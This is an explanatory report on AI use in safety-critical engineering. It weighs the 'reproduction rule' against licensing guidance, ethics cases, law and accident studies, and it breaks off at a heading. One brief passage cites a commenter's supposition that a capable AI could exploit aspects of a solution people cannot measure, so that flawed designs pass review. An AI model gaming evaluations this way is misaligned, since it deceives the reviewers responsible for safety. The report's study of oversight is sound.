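# Using AI for safety-critical engineering decisions that the responsible humans could not solve themselves

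## When engineers rely on AI for problems they cannot solve themselves

Engineers and plant operators now get designs, safety analyses and operating advice from AI models. In this report, "model" means an AI system that gives engineering output or advice, usually a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes documents). The report uses the full names of the physics simulations and statistical models that engineers have used for decades. Some of the work engineers and operators use AI for is safety-critical, meaning a failure can kill or injure people or do severe damage. For such work, most organisations want a human in the loop, which means a person must act or approve before the AI's output takes effect. This person, the reviewer, examines the output and accepts, changes or rejects it.

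Reviewing an AI's answer becomes difficult when the reviewer could not have worked it out herself from the basic physical laws and methods of her field. One response is the reproduction rule, under which people may use AI for a task only if those responsible could reach the result without it. A version is already in force in North Carolina. In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors requires a licensed engineer to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Critics of the rule answer that people can often check results they could not have produced.

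### Two invented cases

In the design case, a structural engineer must decide whether to approve a steel beam that an AI model proposed for the floor above the entrance hall of a public building. The beam is supported at each end, spans 12 metres and has to carry 20 kilonewtons per metre, about the weight of two tonnes. It is much lighter than any beam she would have designed, because its web (the upright plate in the middle of the section) is very thin. The calculation that shows the web to be stable uses a method she does not know. She has the specification, which states what the beam must do and under which loads and conditions. She also has weeks to decide, during which she can read, run other software, ask a colleague, order a test, or reject the design and use an ordinary beam.

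In the operating case, a control-room operator at a chemical plant sees the temperature and pressure in a vessel swing in a pattern that fits none of his procedures. An AI model recommends that he cut the feed and leave the cooling alone, but his instinct is to increase the cooling. He does not understand the disturbance and has only minutes to act. He can follow the advice, use his own judgement, or shut the plant down. Shutdown is his fallback for keeping the plant safe when the AI is wrong or unavailable, but it is expensive and has hazards of its own.

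The two differ most obviously in time, but also in when a mistake comes to light. A bad beam may stand for years before a rare load reveals the flaw, whereas the operator will probably know within the hour whether the advice was good, though by then it may be too late to use that knowledge.

### Where AI sits in engineering work in late 2026

Actual use of AI, at least in nuclear power, is mostly less risky than in either case. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI in 2026 and most accepted. Plants use it largely for paperwork. They must document their response to every potential problem, from a crack in the sidewalk to a fault in the reactor, and the start-up Nuclearn, which claims more than 65 US partners, sells models that search those records and speed up filings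 to the government. According to IEEE Spectrum, the language models of Nuclearn and another supplier, Atomic Canyon, "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) became available to the whole US nuclear fleet in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants: one answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and industry standards, and the other searches for relevant operating experience by meaning as well as keyword. Three industry bodies helped develop and validate the tool, and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) gives its purpose as better-informed decisions and problem-solving. Even a search tool therefore affects engineering judgement, because an operator will decide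 differently if the tool misses a record that matters. World Nuclear News gives no figure for how often this happens. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for later in 2026, which would presumably bring users closer to relying on AI for operating decisions.

AI use has gone further in design and analysis. Bill Gates, founder of the reactor developer TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check the plans and designs of its first Natrium reactor (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, Cowboy State Daily, 2026). Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told the same outlet that AI helps his team draft regulatory and safety documents. He estimated that it gets them 70 to 90% of the way, after which the expert has to examine the result and is responsible for it. This is one user's impression,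 not a measurement, and it leaves open how hard the remaining 10 to 30% is to find.

Laura de Sousa Oliveira of the University of Wyoming gives her language model a narrower role. Her project, which aims to predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel, will use it to link established computer codes, pass data between them and catch common errors. Software that her team already trusts will handle the physics. A reviewer needs to check whether the model connected the right codes in the right way, which is a smaller task than judging a new method.

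The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses AI, and one of its officials says it is taking months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). An applicant may therefore use one model to draft a document that a government reviewer reads with the help of another.

The nearest real counterpart to the operating case, direct control of a plant, comes from Argonne National Laboratory, where engineers tried a diagnostic tool with a language model on a test facility for components of sodium-cooled reactors. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports their claim that the system diagnosed a faulty sensor, explained the fault to the operators and so proved that people can trust it in complex systems. A correct diagnosis of one sensor on a test loop is encouraging, but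 it falls well short of proving that. In January 2025 the nuclear engineer Xingang Zhao argued that AI should help operators and experts to decide and would not replace them, a view that the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) summarises with the words "AI won't take control". By contrast, *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) reports that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a plan in July 2026, not yet carried out, for a layered AI system to control reactors from design through decommissioning.

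Nuclear plants produce more paperwork and operate under closer supervision than most workplaces, so the same pattern may not hold at a bridge design office, an aircraft maker or a refinery.

### Three meanings of "can solve the problem"

The reproduction rule is unclear about what the responsible person must be able to do. People who argue about it tend to have one of three abilities in mind.

The most demanding option is to reproduce the exact result. In the design case, the engineer would have to do the unfamiliar stability calculation herself and arrive at the same plate thickness, which she cannot currently do.

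She can, however, reach an approximate answer by hand. The largest bending moment in her beam, a measure of how hard the load bends it, follows from a formula that every structural engineer learns:

M = wL²/8 = 20 × 12² / 8 = 360 kilonewton-metres,

where w is the load per metre and L the span. The formula needs nothing but load and span, so it holds for the strange beam as well as for an ordinary one. If the model's calculation starts from a moment of 36, she has caught a tenfold error in a minute. If it starts from 360, she knows that this step is right and still has no idea whether the thin web will buckle. An approximate answer rules out gross mistakes in the quantities that it covers. The operator might attempt something similar with a rough balance of the heat that the reaction releases and the heat that the cooling removes, if he has the figures and the nerve to do arithmetic while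 the alarms are sounding.

The remaining ability is to understand the reasoning well enough to challenge it. The engineer might ask whether the method assumes a perfectly flat plate, how much a small dent would reduce the plate's strength, and whether anyone has tested the method on webs this thin. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described a similar standard for her staff in September 2026. She wants them to be able to check what an AI produces, "challenge the result", and recognise when their own judgement has to take precedence, but her standard does not require them to produce the result unaided.

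Being able to reproduce a result exactly does not guarantee the other abilities. An engineer can reproduce a result to the last digit by following a procedure she does not understand, and she will then repeat any error in it. A colleague who has spent years looking at buckled plates may see at once that the calculation ignores dents, yet be unable to redo it.

### Whose ability counts

The North Carolina wording applies to the individual licensee, but engineers mostly work in groups, and a problem that one person cannot solve may be routine for her team or organisation. The engineer in the design case does not know the method, but she has weeks to get help. A colleague may have studied it, and if none has, her firm can hire a specialist.

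The operator can consult only the people on his shift. A process engineer who could explain the disturbance may well work for the same company, but she is asleep at home, and her knowledge can't help him in the next ten minutes unless somebody has already turned it into a procedure, a training exercise or an automatic protection. An organisation can therefore be capable of solving a problem that the person who has to act on it cannot solve. How much it can help him depends on how much time he has.

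Organisations also lose abilities as experienced staff retire. The IEEE Spectrum report describes a highly skilled nuclear workforce that is shrinking quickly, which is part of the case for the new tools. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 US reactors and was among NIVA's early users, hopes that AI will support what one of its executives calls knowledge transfer. A well-indexed archive helps new employees, but they cannot ask follow-up questions of an author who has retired. A company that treats its archive as a substitute for expertise may find that none of its employees can still challenge the archive's contents.

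### What the human in the loop is there to do

The term "human in the loop" covers jobs that have little in common. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies them using computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. It starts from the oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. The machine represents the AI system and its workflow, and the oracle represents the person. Despite the name, the paper does not assume that the person answers correctly, or even consistently.

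What matters in their scheme is the number of real queries. A question to the human is a real query if different answers send the computation down different branches and those branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. A question whose answer makes no difference to what can come out is not real. Nor does the power to stop the machine count. This gives three classes:

| Class | Exact condition | Design case | Operating case |
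|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The machine puts questions to the human, but none is a real query | She may sign or refuse the one beam on offer | He may let the system's chosen action go ahead or block it |
| Endpoint action | The machine makes exactly one real query, then halts at once with the answer as its output | She chooses among several finished beams | He reads the advice and decides which action the plant will take |
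| Involved interaction | The machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance | She rules out thin webs, asks for stiffeners, and the model recalculates each time | He reports readings, questions a sensor, and gets revised advice |

The mathematical names come from the theory of reductions. One problem reduces to another if a machine that can consult the answers to the second can solve the first. Under trivial monitoring, the machine computes a total function, which gives a fixed output for every input regardless of what the human thinks. An endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine consults the answers once, at the end. An involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can consult them many times.

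Engineers may dislike that a reviewer who can only approve or refuse a finished design falls under trivial monitoring, like the driver in the paper's example who can only accept or reject the single route a navigation system offers. "Trivial" describes her influence on the content of the answer, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that she can still have a crucial safety role. They expect her to fail by tiring, trusting the machine too readily, or lacking the courage to say no. With an endpoint action, the person makes only one decision, which an unclear display or too little time can spoil. Involved interaction gives the human the most power, but it also brings muddled roles, fatigue, and long exchanges that look like scrutiny but don't change the outcome.

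The paper favours involved interaction, partly because each real query reveals a little of what the machine is doing. It concedes that after a long exchange it becomes hard to tell whether the human or the machine caused a failure. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurement of how often reviewers in each class catch errors. The scheme also doesn't account for what people find manageable. For example, one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options could in principle replace twenty yes-or-no questions, but a person could only use the questions.

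The paper's most useful remark for the reproduction rule, though brief, is that a reviewer who has to correct the output effectively needs to be as capable as the machine at the original task. A reviewer who may abort the task only needs to recognise that there is an error. The structural engineer can abort easily, because an ordinary beam will do. The operator can abort too, but that means a shutdown. Where there is no safe way to abort, the case for requiring that people can do the work themselves is much stronger.

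### Why the reproduction rule is disputed

Combining three meanings of "can solve" with three candidates for whose ability counts gives nine possible rules. North Carolina's text, on its face, is the strictest because it requires exact reproduction by the individual, and both invented cases fail it. The most lenient rule requires only that somebody in the organisation could challenge the reasoning. The beam case might pass that test once the firm had found its specialist. The operating case may also pass because the organisation has a process engineer, even though that engineer is asleep at home and cannot help the operator in the minutes he has.

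Supporters of a strict rule argue that someone who cannot solve a problem is poorly equipped to notice a wrong answer to it, and will be helpless when the AI is unavailable. Opponents reply that noticing an error can take less skill than producing the answer, and that engineers already depend on software whose results they could never reproduce by hand. They can also point out that the rule withdraws help where people need it most. Without the advice, the operator still does not understand the disturbance, and he has only minutes to choose between trusting his instinct about the cooling and shutting the plant down.

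## What engineering boards, regulators and laws require of the person who approves

Most of the written rules on approving AI output apply to engineers who sign designs. In the US, each state has a board that licenses engineers and can discipline them. A licensed engineer may sign and seal a document only if she was in responsible charge of the work, meaning that she directed and controlled it. Since 2024 the boards have been deciding what this means when an AI model did much of the work, and they have reached different conclusions.

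### What North Carolina's wording demands

The guidelines of the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, approved on 16 July 2025, require a licensee to be able to reproduce the AI's output without AI, to control the work directly and to oversee all the data that goes into the model. She does not have to reproduce the output every time. The board excludes only AI programs, so she may use a spreadsheet, a design manual or a finite-element program, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. The engineer in the design case would not have to learn to do her stability calculation by hand. She would arguably comply if she spent two of her weeks learning to analyse the web with conventional software.

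It is less clear what counts as the same output. A language model may word a report differently each time it runs, so the board can't reasonably expect her to reproduce the text word for word. Reproducing a design could mean at least two things. She might check the model's beam in her own software and confirm that the web does not buckle, which reproduces the safety result but not the search that led to such a thin plate. Or she might design a heavier beam that carries the same load, which solves the client's problem without reproducing anything the model did. The board seems to allow some flexibility later in the guidelines, where it asks that licensees be able to understand and replicate the results and, "if necessary", reproduce them. It does not explain when that would be necessary.

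The binding rule behind the guidelines is less strict. North Carolina's code, in the version on Justia current to September 2024, requires an engineer in responsible charge to have full professional knowledge of the work and the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress. She must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that she is proficient. The code does not require her to reproduce a result, so an engineer facing discipline could argue that the guidelines go beyond the law. The code would still require her to prove that she was in responsible charge. The guidelines list the records to keep for this purpose, including the model's inputs and outputs, her assessment of the tool and how she validated the results.

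The guidelines advise licensees not to use AI on a project unless they already have established competence through education *and* experience, whereas the code requires education *or* experience. The board may not have intended the difference, but taken literally, the guidelines would stop a newly qualified engineer from using AI on work that she may lawfully do without it.

North Carolina's code also lets an engineer accept a project partly outside her field if licensed and competent colleagues or consultants do the other parts. A note under the seal states who is responsible for what. In the design case, a buckling specialist could take responsibility for the web.

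### The ethics case on AI and responsible charge

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US professional society, defines responsible charge in its position statement *Responsible Charge* as active engagement in the engineering process from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions herself or supervise the people who make them, and reviewing drawings after others have prepared them is not enough. An engineer who can only approve or refuse an AI model's finished beam design would not meet this definition, however carefully she checked the design. She would meet it more easily if she had set the constraints, ruled out some options and questioned the model along the way.

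NSPE applied the definition to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, one of five new cases that its *PE Matters* (2025) announced that September. Engineer A is a licensed environmental engineer who has strong technical skills but is less confident in writing. A client wants a report on a newly recognised groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that Engineer A has observed for more than a year, as well as plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer B, the mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts, has recently retired. Engineer A turns to AI software for both jobs, including a newly released drafting tool that Engineer A has never used.

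Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases that the software might have copied. Engineer A gives the design documents only a cursory review and makes some adjustments for the site. Engineer A does not mention the AI in either. The client finds the report satisfactory, though it reads as if two people had written it. The client also finds misaligned dimensions in the design documents, which lack safety features required by local regulations.

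The ethics board judged the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had verified the text, but had put the client's private information into an open AI system without permission and had left out technical citations. The board held that using AI for the design documents was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without having maintained responsible charge. The board was less consistent on disclosure. In its discussion, it found that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the society's code, but in its conclusion, it found no obligation to disclose unless the contract requires it and only encouraged engineers to consider disclosing.

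The board compares the model to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, then challenge the result and understand it before accepting it. This comes close to requiring that the engineer be able to challenge the model's reasoning, but it doesn't require the engineer to reproduce it.

In this case, the report that was checked thoroughly was sound and the design that was checked cursorily was faulty. The board therefore did not have to decide the hardest situation, in which an engineer checks thoroughly but misses an error because she lacks the knowledge to recognise it. The client also found the design's faults, which many clients could not have done.

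### How the society dealt with earlier software

NSPE once took a position nearly as strict as the reproduction rule and later withdrew it. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans he had no time to check in detail, because he trusted the engineers who had prepared them. The ethics board found this unethical and read "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to perform every task behind a drawing before sealing it. Practising engineers objected that hardly anyone worked that way.

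The board relaxed its position in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, which dealt with computer-assisted drafting and design. It accepted that the code of ethics must not set an "impossible or idealistic standard", and held that an engineer may seal work that others prepared, with or without a computer, if she is competent and has reviewed it "in some detail". In the same opinion, the board warned against adopting a computer's solution that the engineer neither prepared nor fully understands merely because the system has been right before. Critics of the reproduction rule can cite the change as a precedent. Its supporters can reply that the chief engineer was relying on trained colleagues who could explain their choices, and that the board relaxed its demand for personal preparation but still required understanding.

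In NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, a chemical engineer with no construction experience bought a disc marketed as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, and began to offer construction design. The board found this unethical, reasoning that an engineer cannot acquire competence by buying a tool, and compared the purchase to a mail-order diploma. In Case 24-2, the board distinguished the chemical engineer from Engineer A, who was competent in the field but had supervised the software poorly.

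The engineer in the design case is competent in structures but new to the method, which puts her between Engineer A and the chemical engineer. Which one she is more like depends on how narrowly one defines her field, and the opinions give little guidance on that.

### Rules that ask for checking

Other bodies require the engineer to check AI output but not to be able to produce it herself. In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as another software tool and sees no need for new rules. It says licensees should review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles, and should not use AI on projects where they lack established competence.

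The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the US licensing boards, adopted a position statement in 2025 that goes somewhat further. It requires "independent checks" before anyone uses an AI result, and asks for verifiable results with documented methods, data sources and assumptions. This could be easier to satisfy than North Carolina's guidelines, because an engineer might confirm by a load test that a beam is strong enough without being able to repeat the calculation behind it. The council also forbids engineers to use AI to practise outside their competence, so a load test would not excuse the chemical engineer with the disc. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to licensees in January 2026 in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, noting that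 Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

Alberta's regulator took a different approach from North Carolina's in the same month, July 2025. APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) tells engineers to treat AI results no differently from those of software, calculators or lookup tables, and to show due diligence in confirming that they are accurate and appropriate. It also says engineers should not use an AI tool unless they have the training to understand its limitations and the validity of its results. The comparison with a calculator is less permissive than it sounds, because due diligence depends on how reliable the tool is. A calculator gives the same right answer every time, and few engineers check its multiplication. An AI model can state a wrong answer fluently, so meeting the same duty should take much more work.

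Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, made that difference explicit in July 2026. Cortis, Edman and colleagues, in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, point out that many AI systems are probabilistic and can produce plausible answers with errors or omissions. Engineers should treat their output as preliminary. They should approve only work that they understand "sufficiently" and can justify from established principles, evidence and standards. The note sorts uses into three tiers:

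| Risk | Typical use | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Improving wording, formatting, summarising non-critical information | A basic review for accuracy |
| Medium | Drafting technical summaries, supporting preliminary analysis | A competent engineer reviews the output against known data, calculations or standards |
| High | Influencing design decisions, safety-critical elements or formal sign-off | Formal verification and validation, traceable sources and assumptions, and an independent review |

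Verification here means checking that the output is correct, and validation means confirming that it suits its purpose. The thin-webbed beam belongs in the top tier, so a second reviewer would examine it however well its designer understood it. That review guards against the designer's blind spot only if the reviewer does not share it. Cortis and colleagues do not define "sufficiently", and two conscientious engineers could disagree about whether following the steps of an unfamiliar calculation is enough.

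Florida's rule is the oldest and least demanding. The Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993) makes engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. It lets them decide how to check those results, though Florida's other rules on responsible charge still apply.

### How a board would find out

Zana Raybon, the executive director of Florida's engineering board, doubts that the old framework is enough. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025) asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm produced. She answers by restating the law, which says that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility and that AI may assist but not replace the engineer's judgement. Her answer establishes who is accountable, but not whether that engineer is able to review what the algorithm produced.

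Boards usually examine an engineer's review only after something has gone wrong, and they appear to do so rarely. The newsletter that carried Raybon's article reports that Florida renewed 41,603 engineering licences in the year to June 2025 and processed 192 complaints about engineering practice, half of them legally sufficient to pursue. These figures cover all engineering work, with or without AI.

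In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes that investigators handling complaints involving AI ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the licensee used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the licensee accepted full responsibility for the output. She recommends that firms start by using AI for scheduling, summaries and other administrative work before using it on anything an engineer will seal. She expects guidance to differ between states for some time. An engineer licensed in both Texas and North Carolina already has to work with two standards.

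### Human oversight in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act regulates certain AI systems, whoever uses them. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

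Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a Californian bill, SB 833, that would require real-time monitoring and human approval before an AI system carries out actions in critical infrastructure. The operator in the chemical plant already gives that kind of approval, because nothing happens until he acts. If the bill covered his plant, it would guarantee that he was at the controls, but this would help little if he did not understand the disturbance.

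The texts therefore differ in what they require of the person, and also in their legal force:

| Text | Standing | Must the person be competent? |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Guidelines under a binding rule | Yes, and able to reproduce the output |
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Ethics opinion of a professional society | Yes, and involved throughout |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Advisory opinion | Yes |
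| APEGA | Practice notice | Yes, including in the limits of AI |
| Cortis and colleagues | Advice to the profession | Yes, with independent review at high risk |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, with these duties postponed | Yes, with training and authority |
| California's SB 833, as Htin describes it | Bill | Requires monitoring and approval |

The professional bodies in the table infer a reviewer's ability to catch errors from a licence, experience or records of what the reviewer did. None of them asks for evidence that its reviewers catch errors at any particular rate.

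### The criticism that oversight comes without capacity

Htin, an AI governance lawyer, argues that lawmakers require human oversight without ensuring that people can provide it. People watching a system that is nearly always right lose attention, and some systems detect patterns that no human can see. The person in the loop then becomes a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures she could not have prevented. This criticism is too broad for the EU, where Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have competence and training, although training does not establish that they will notice when a system is wrong. The criticism applies more strongly to rules that require only a person's approval.

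Htin develops the point through the Learned Hand formula, which US courts use to decide whether someone was negligent. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that the thin web has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collapse that costs $200 million. Then P × L is $20,000. If a specialist would check the web for $5,000, the engineer is negligent if she does not hire one. If the only adequate check were a full-scale test costing $100,000, the formula would excuse her for skipping it, and the beam would go up unchecked.

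Htin argues that when a person cannot verify the output, the burden B approaches infinity and the formula stops giving useful guidance. This argument applies better to the operator, who has no time to get help, than to the engineer. However, the operator can still shut the plant down, and a court could treat the cost of a shutdown as the burden. The calculation would then be possible again, but it would not concern checking the advice.

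Htin would therefore shift much of the duty from the individual to the companies that deploy AI in high-stakes work. These companies would have to train operators on the system's failures as well as its normal use, show them when it is outside the conditions it was trained for, and sometimes deliberately slow them down. A judge, for instance, might have to record her own reasoning before seeing a risk score. The engineer could easily sketch her own beam before opening the model's proposal, but the same precaution would take up minutes that the operator may need.

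Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show that they had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would give them a reason to build systems that people can supervise. It would also let them defend themselves with paperwork, and complete development records do not show that an operator on a night shift could have spotted the error.

Engineering firms seem to accept that responsibility will stay with the engineer. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US association of engineering companies, based *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) on 21 interviews with firms, public clients, technology suppliers, lawyers, insurers, licensing officials and consultants. All the groups agreed that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver. The interviews were not meant to measure opinion across the profession, and agreement about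 who is responsible is little evidence of how well anyone checks the work. Still, the institute partly answers Htin's concern about blame by treating AI risk as a problem for the whole firm, which has to provide verification, training and governance to support the engineer who signs.

Htin also wants developers and deployers to report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that courts can estimate P from experience. The database would record errors that reviewers missed, but calculating how often reviewers fail would also require a count of the errors they caught.

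## The argument that operators must be able to solve the problem themselves

Most engineering boards want a reviewer to be competent. North Carolina's board also wants her to be able to produce the AI's result herself. The argument for that extra demand has five premises:

1. The model will sometimes be wrong in ways that its output does not show.
2. Someone must notice the error before it does harm.
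3. Only a person who could solve the problem without the model can notice.
4. If the model fails in operation, someone must take over from it.
5. Nobody can answer for a decision he does not understand.

The premises give three separate arguments for the conclusion, the reproduction rule. Premises 1 to 3 are about catching errors, premise 4 is about taking over, and premise 5 is about responsibility. A critic who defeats one argument still has to answer the other two.

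In the design case, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3. The model has no further role once the beam is in place, so nobody has to take over from it. But the engineer must be able to find out, in the weeks she has, whether the thin web will buckle. If she can do that with a load test or a specialist's review, she can notice the error without being able to solve the problem herself.

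The operating case depends on premise 4. Even if the operator could tell that the model's advice was wrong, he would not know what to do about the pressure swings. But premise 4 leads to the reproduction rule only if the person who takes over has to solve the problem. If the plant has a safe shutdown, he only has to know when and how to use it. The crew of an aircraft over the ocean has no such option, so somebody on board must be able to fly.

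The argument has other gaps. The "someone" in premise 2 need not be a person, because a runtime monitor (a simple, separately verified device that overrides a complex controller near a limit) may catch a rising temperature that the operator misses. Premise 3 makes the ability to solve the problem necessary for noticing an error, but a reviewer with that ability may still accept a wrong answer because she trusts the machine.

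### Why a client who knows little gets bad work

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, defends something close to premise 3. He opposes handing AI the job of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot make the client understand why this is impossible, because the client knows too little. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck whenever people outsource thinking they could not do themselves.

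Such a client may ask for the wrong thing or misread the answer. She also can't tell an expert from a confident impostor, and with an AI model she can't tell whether her prompt has produced expert reasoning or an imitation of it. Worst of all, she may never find out that anything went wrong, and then she can't improve by trial and error. The structural engineer could end up in this position if she took "the web is stable" to describe real steel plates when the calculation had ignored dents.

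In the comments under his post, Wentworth offers anecdotal evidence. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and the app was slow and buggy. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, replied that nobody needs to know how to code to notice that. Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed, but said he had no way of picking a competent developer beforehand and couldn't afford to pay for one app after another until he found one. With a beam, noticing a defect this late may be fatal rather than just a nuisance.

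Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives a reason to doubt even the milder standard that a reviewer must be able to challenge the model's reasoning. A layman can raise objections with an expert, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are good. If the engineer asks the model about dents and gets a fluent explanation of why they don't matter, she has to evaluate that explanation, which is roughly the problem she started with. She is still better placed than Hardwig's layman (his example is himself trying to assess relativity), because she understands buckling in general and can read up on the method.

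A commenter called aysja adds that a capable AI could exploit aspects of a proposed solution that people do not know how to measure. Even without deceit, a program that searches for the lightest beam that passes a set of checks will tend to choose a design with flaws those checks miss, and a reviewer who relies on the same checks will approve it.

Wentworth accepts that outsourcing can work when the client could have done the job herself, when the work only has to impress non-experts, or when she is buying a standardised product. He thinks such products are good mainly because experts can tell when other experts are getting them wrong. An ordinary beam from a manufacturer's catalogue is standardised in this sense, unlike the thin-webbed one. Structural engineering also has more tests and settled methods than alignment research does. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that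 other technical fields will also have trouble evaluating AI work, but that the money at stake should draw a lot of effort into fixing the problem.

Wentworth's argument also supports a ban less than it seems to. He expects a client who knows somewhat more to be somewhat less likely to miss a mistake. That is a reason to train reviewers, and his own advice is to learn more about the field, but it does not show that there is a threshold of ability below which nobody should use AI. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the post, objects more directly that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, which would make premise 3 false in many cases. Kosoy still wants people to move one step at a time and reflect at length on each proposal, which the engineer can do but the operator can't.

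### Taking over and taking the blame

Two accidents that Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* show what taking over can involve. Both concern conventional automation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and overrode a safety system that was working correctly, shutting off backup pumps that it had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

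On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. Lowering the nose is the basic remedy for a stall. But the angle had become so steep that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning, and each time a pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

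The Air France accident supports premise 4, because somebody had to fly the aircraft. It gives less support to the reproduction rule. The pilots would presumably have passed a written test on stall recovery, and Elish thinks they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But they lacked clear information, and the two junior pilots had little experience of flying without heavy automation. Knowing the answer in principle is a weaker safeguard than being able to produce it amid alarms, and a company that wants the stronger safeguard has to keep its operators in practice.

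Elish focuses mainly on who got the blame. News coverage of both accidents concentrated on the operators, even though designers and managers had shaped what the operators could see and do. She calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure he had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Operators are not always blamed, however. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction unless patients reported pain, and investigators had months to trace the fault before the story became public.

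This bears on premise 5, since it seems unfair to make someone answer for a decision he had no means of judging. The reproduction rule would remove that unfairness, but it would not help an operator who understood his plant perfectly and had a misleading gauge. This is because Elish objects to blame without control, and control requires more than understanding. She suggests that certification should cover how people and machines work together, which puts more of the burden on designers and regulators.

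Premise 5 also depends on what it means to "answer for" a decision. If it means explaining the engineering reasons, the premise is close to true by definition. If it means accepting the consequences, a company can answer for a beam that none of its directors understands by paying for the damage. It could also mean something in between. Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence, provided one has good reasons to think that someone else has it. The engineer could then answer for the beam by explaining why she trusted the specialist who checked it. That answer has some substance, though many professional bodies would want more from her.

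Whether responsibility is assigned fairly and clearly is a separate question from how often accidents happen. Elish notes that automation has made flying significantly safer in recent decades, so an industry can blame its operators unfairly while its accident rate falls. A rule could also make responsibility perfectly clear but lead to more accidents by keeping useful advice from the people who need it. Anyone who defends the reproduction rule on premise 5 alone has to be willing to accept that outcome.

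### No single person could design an airliner

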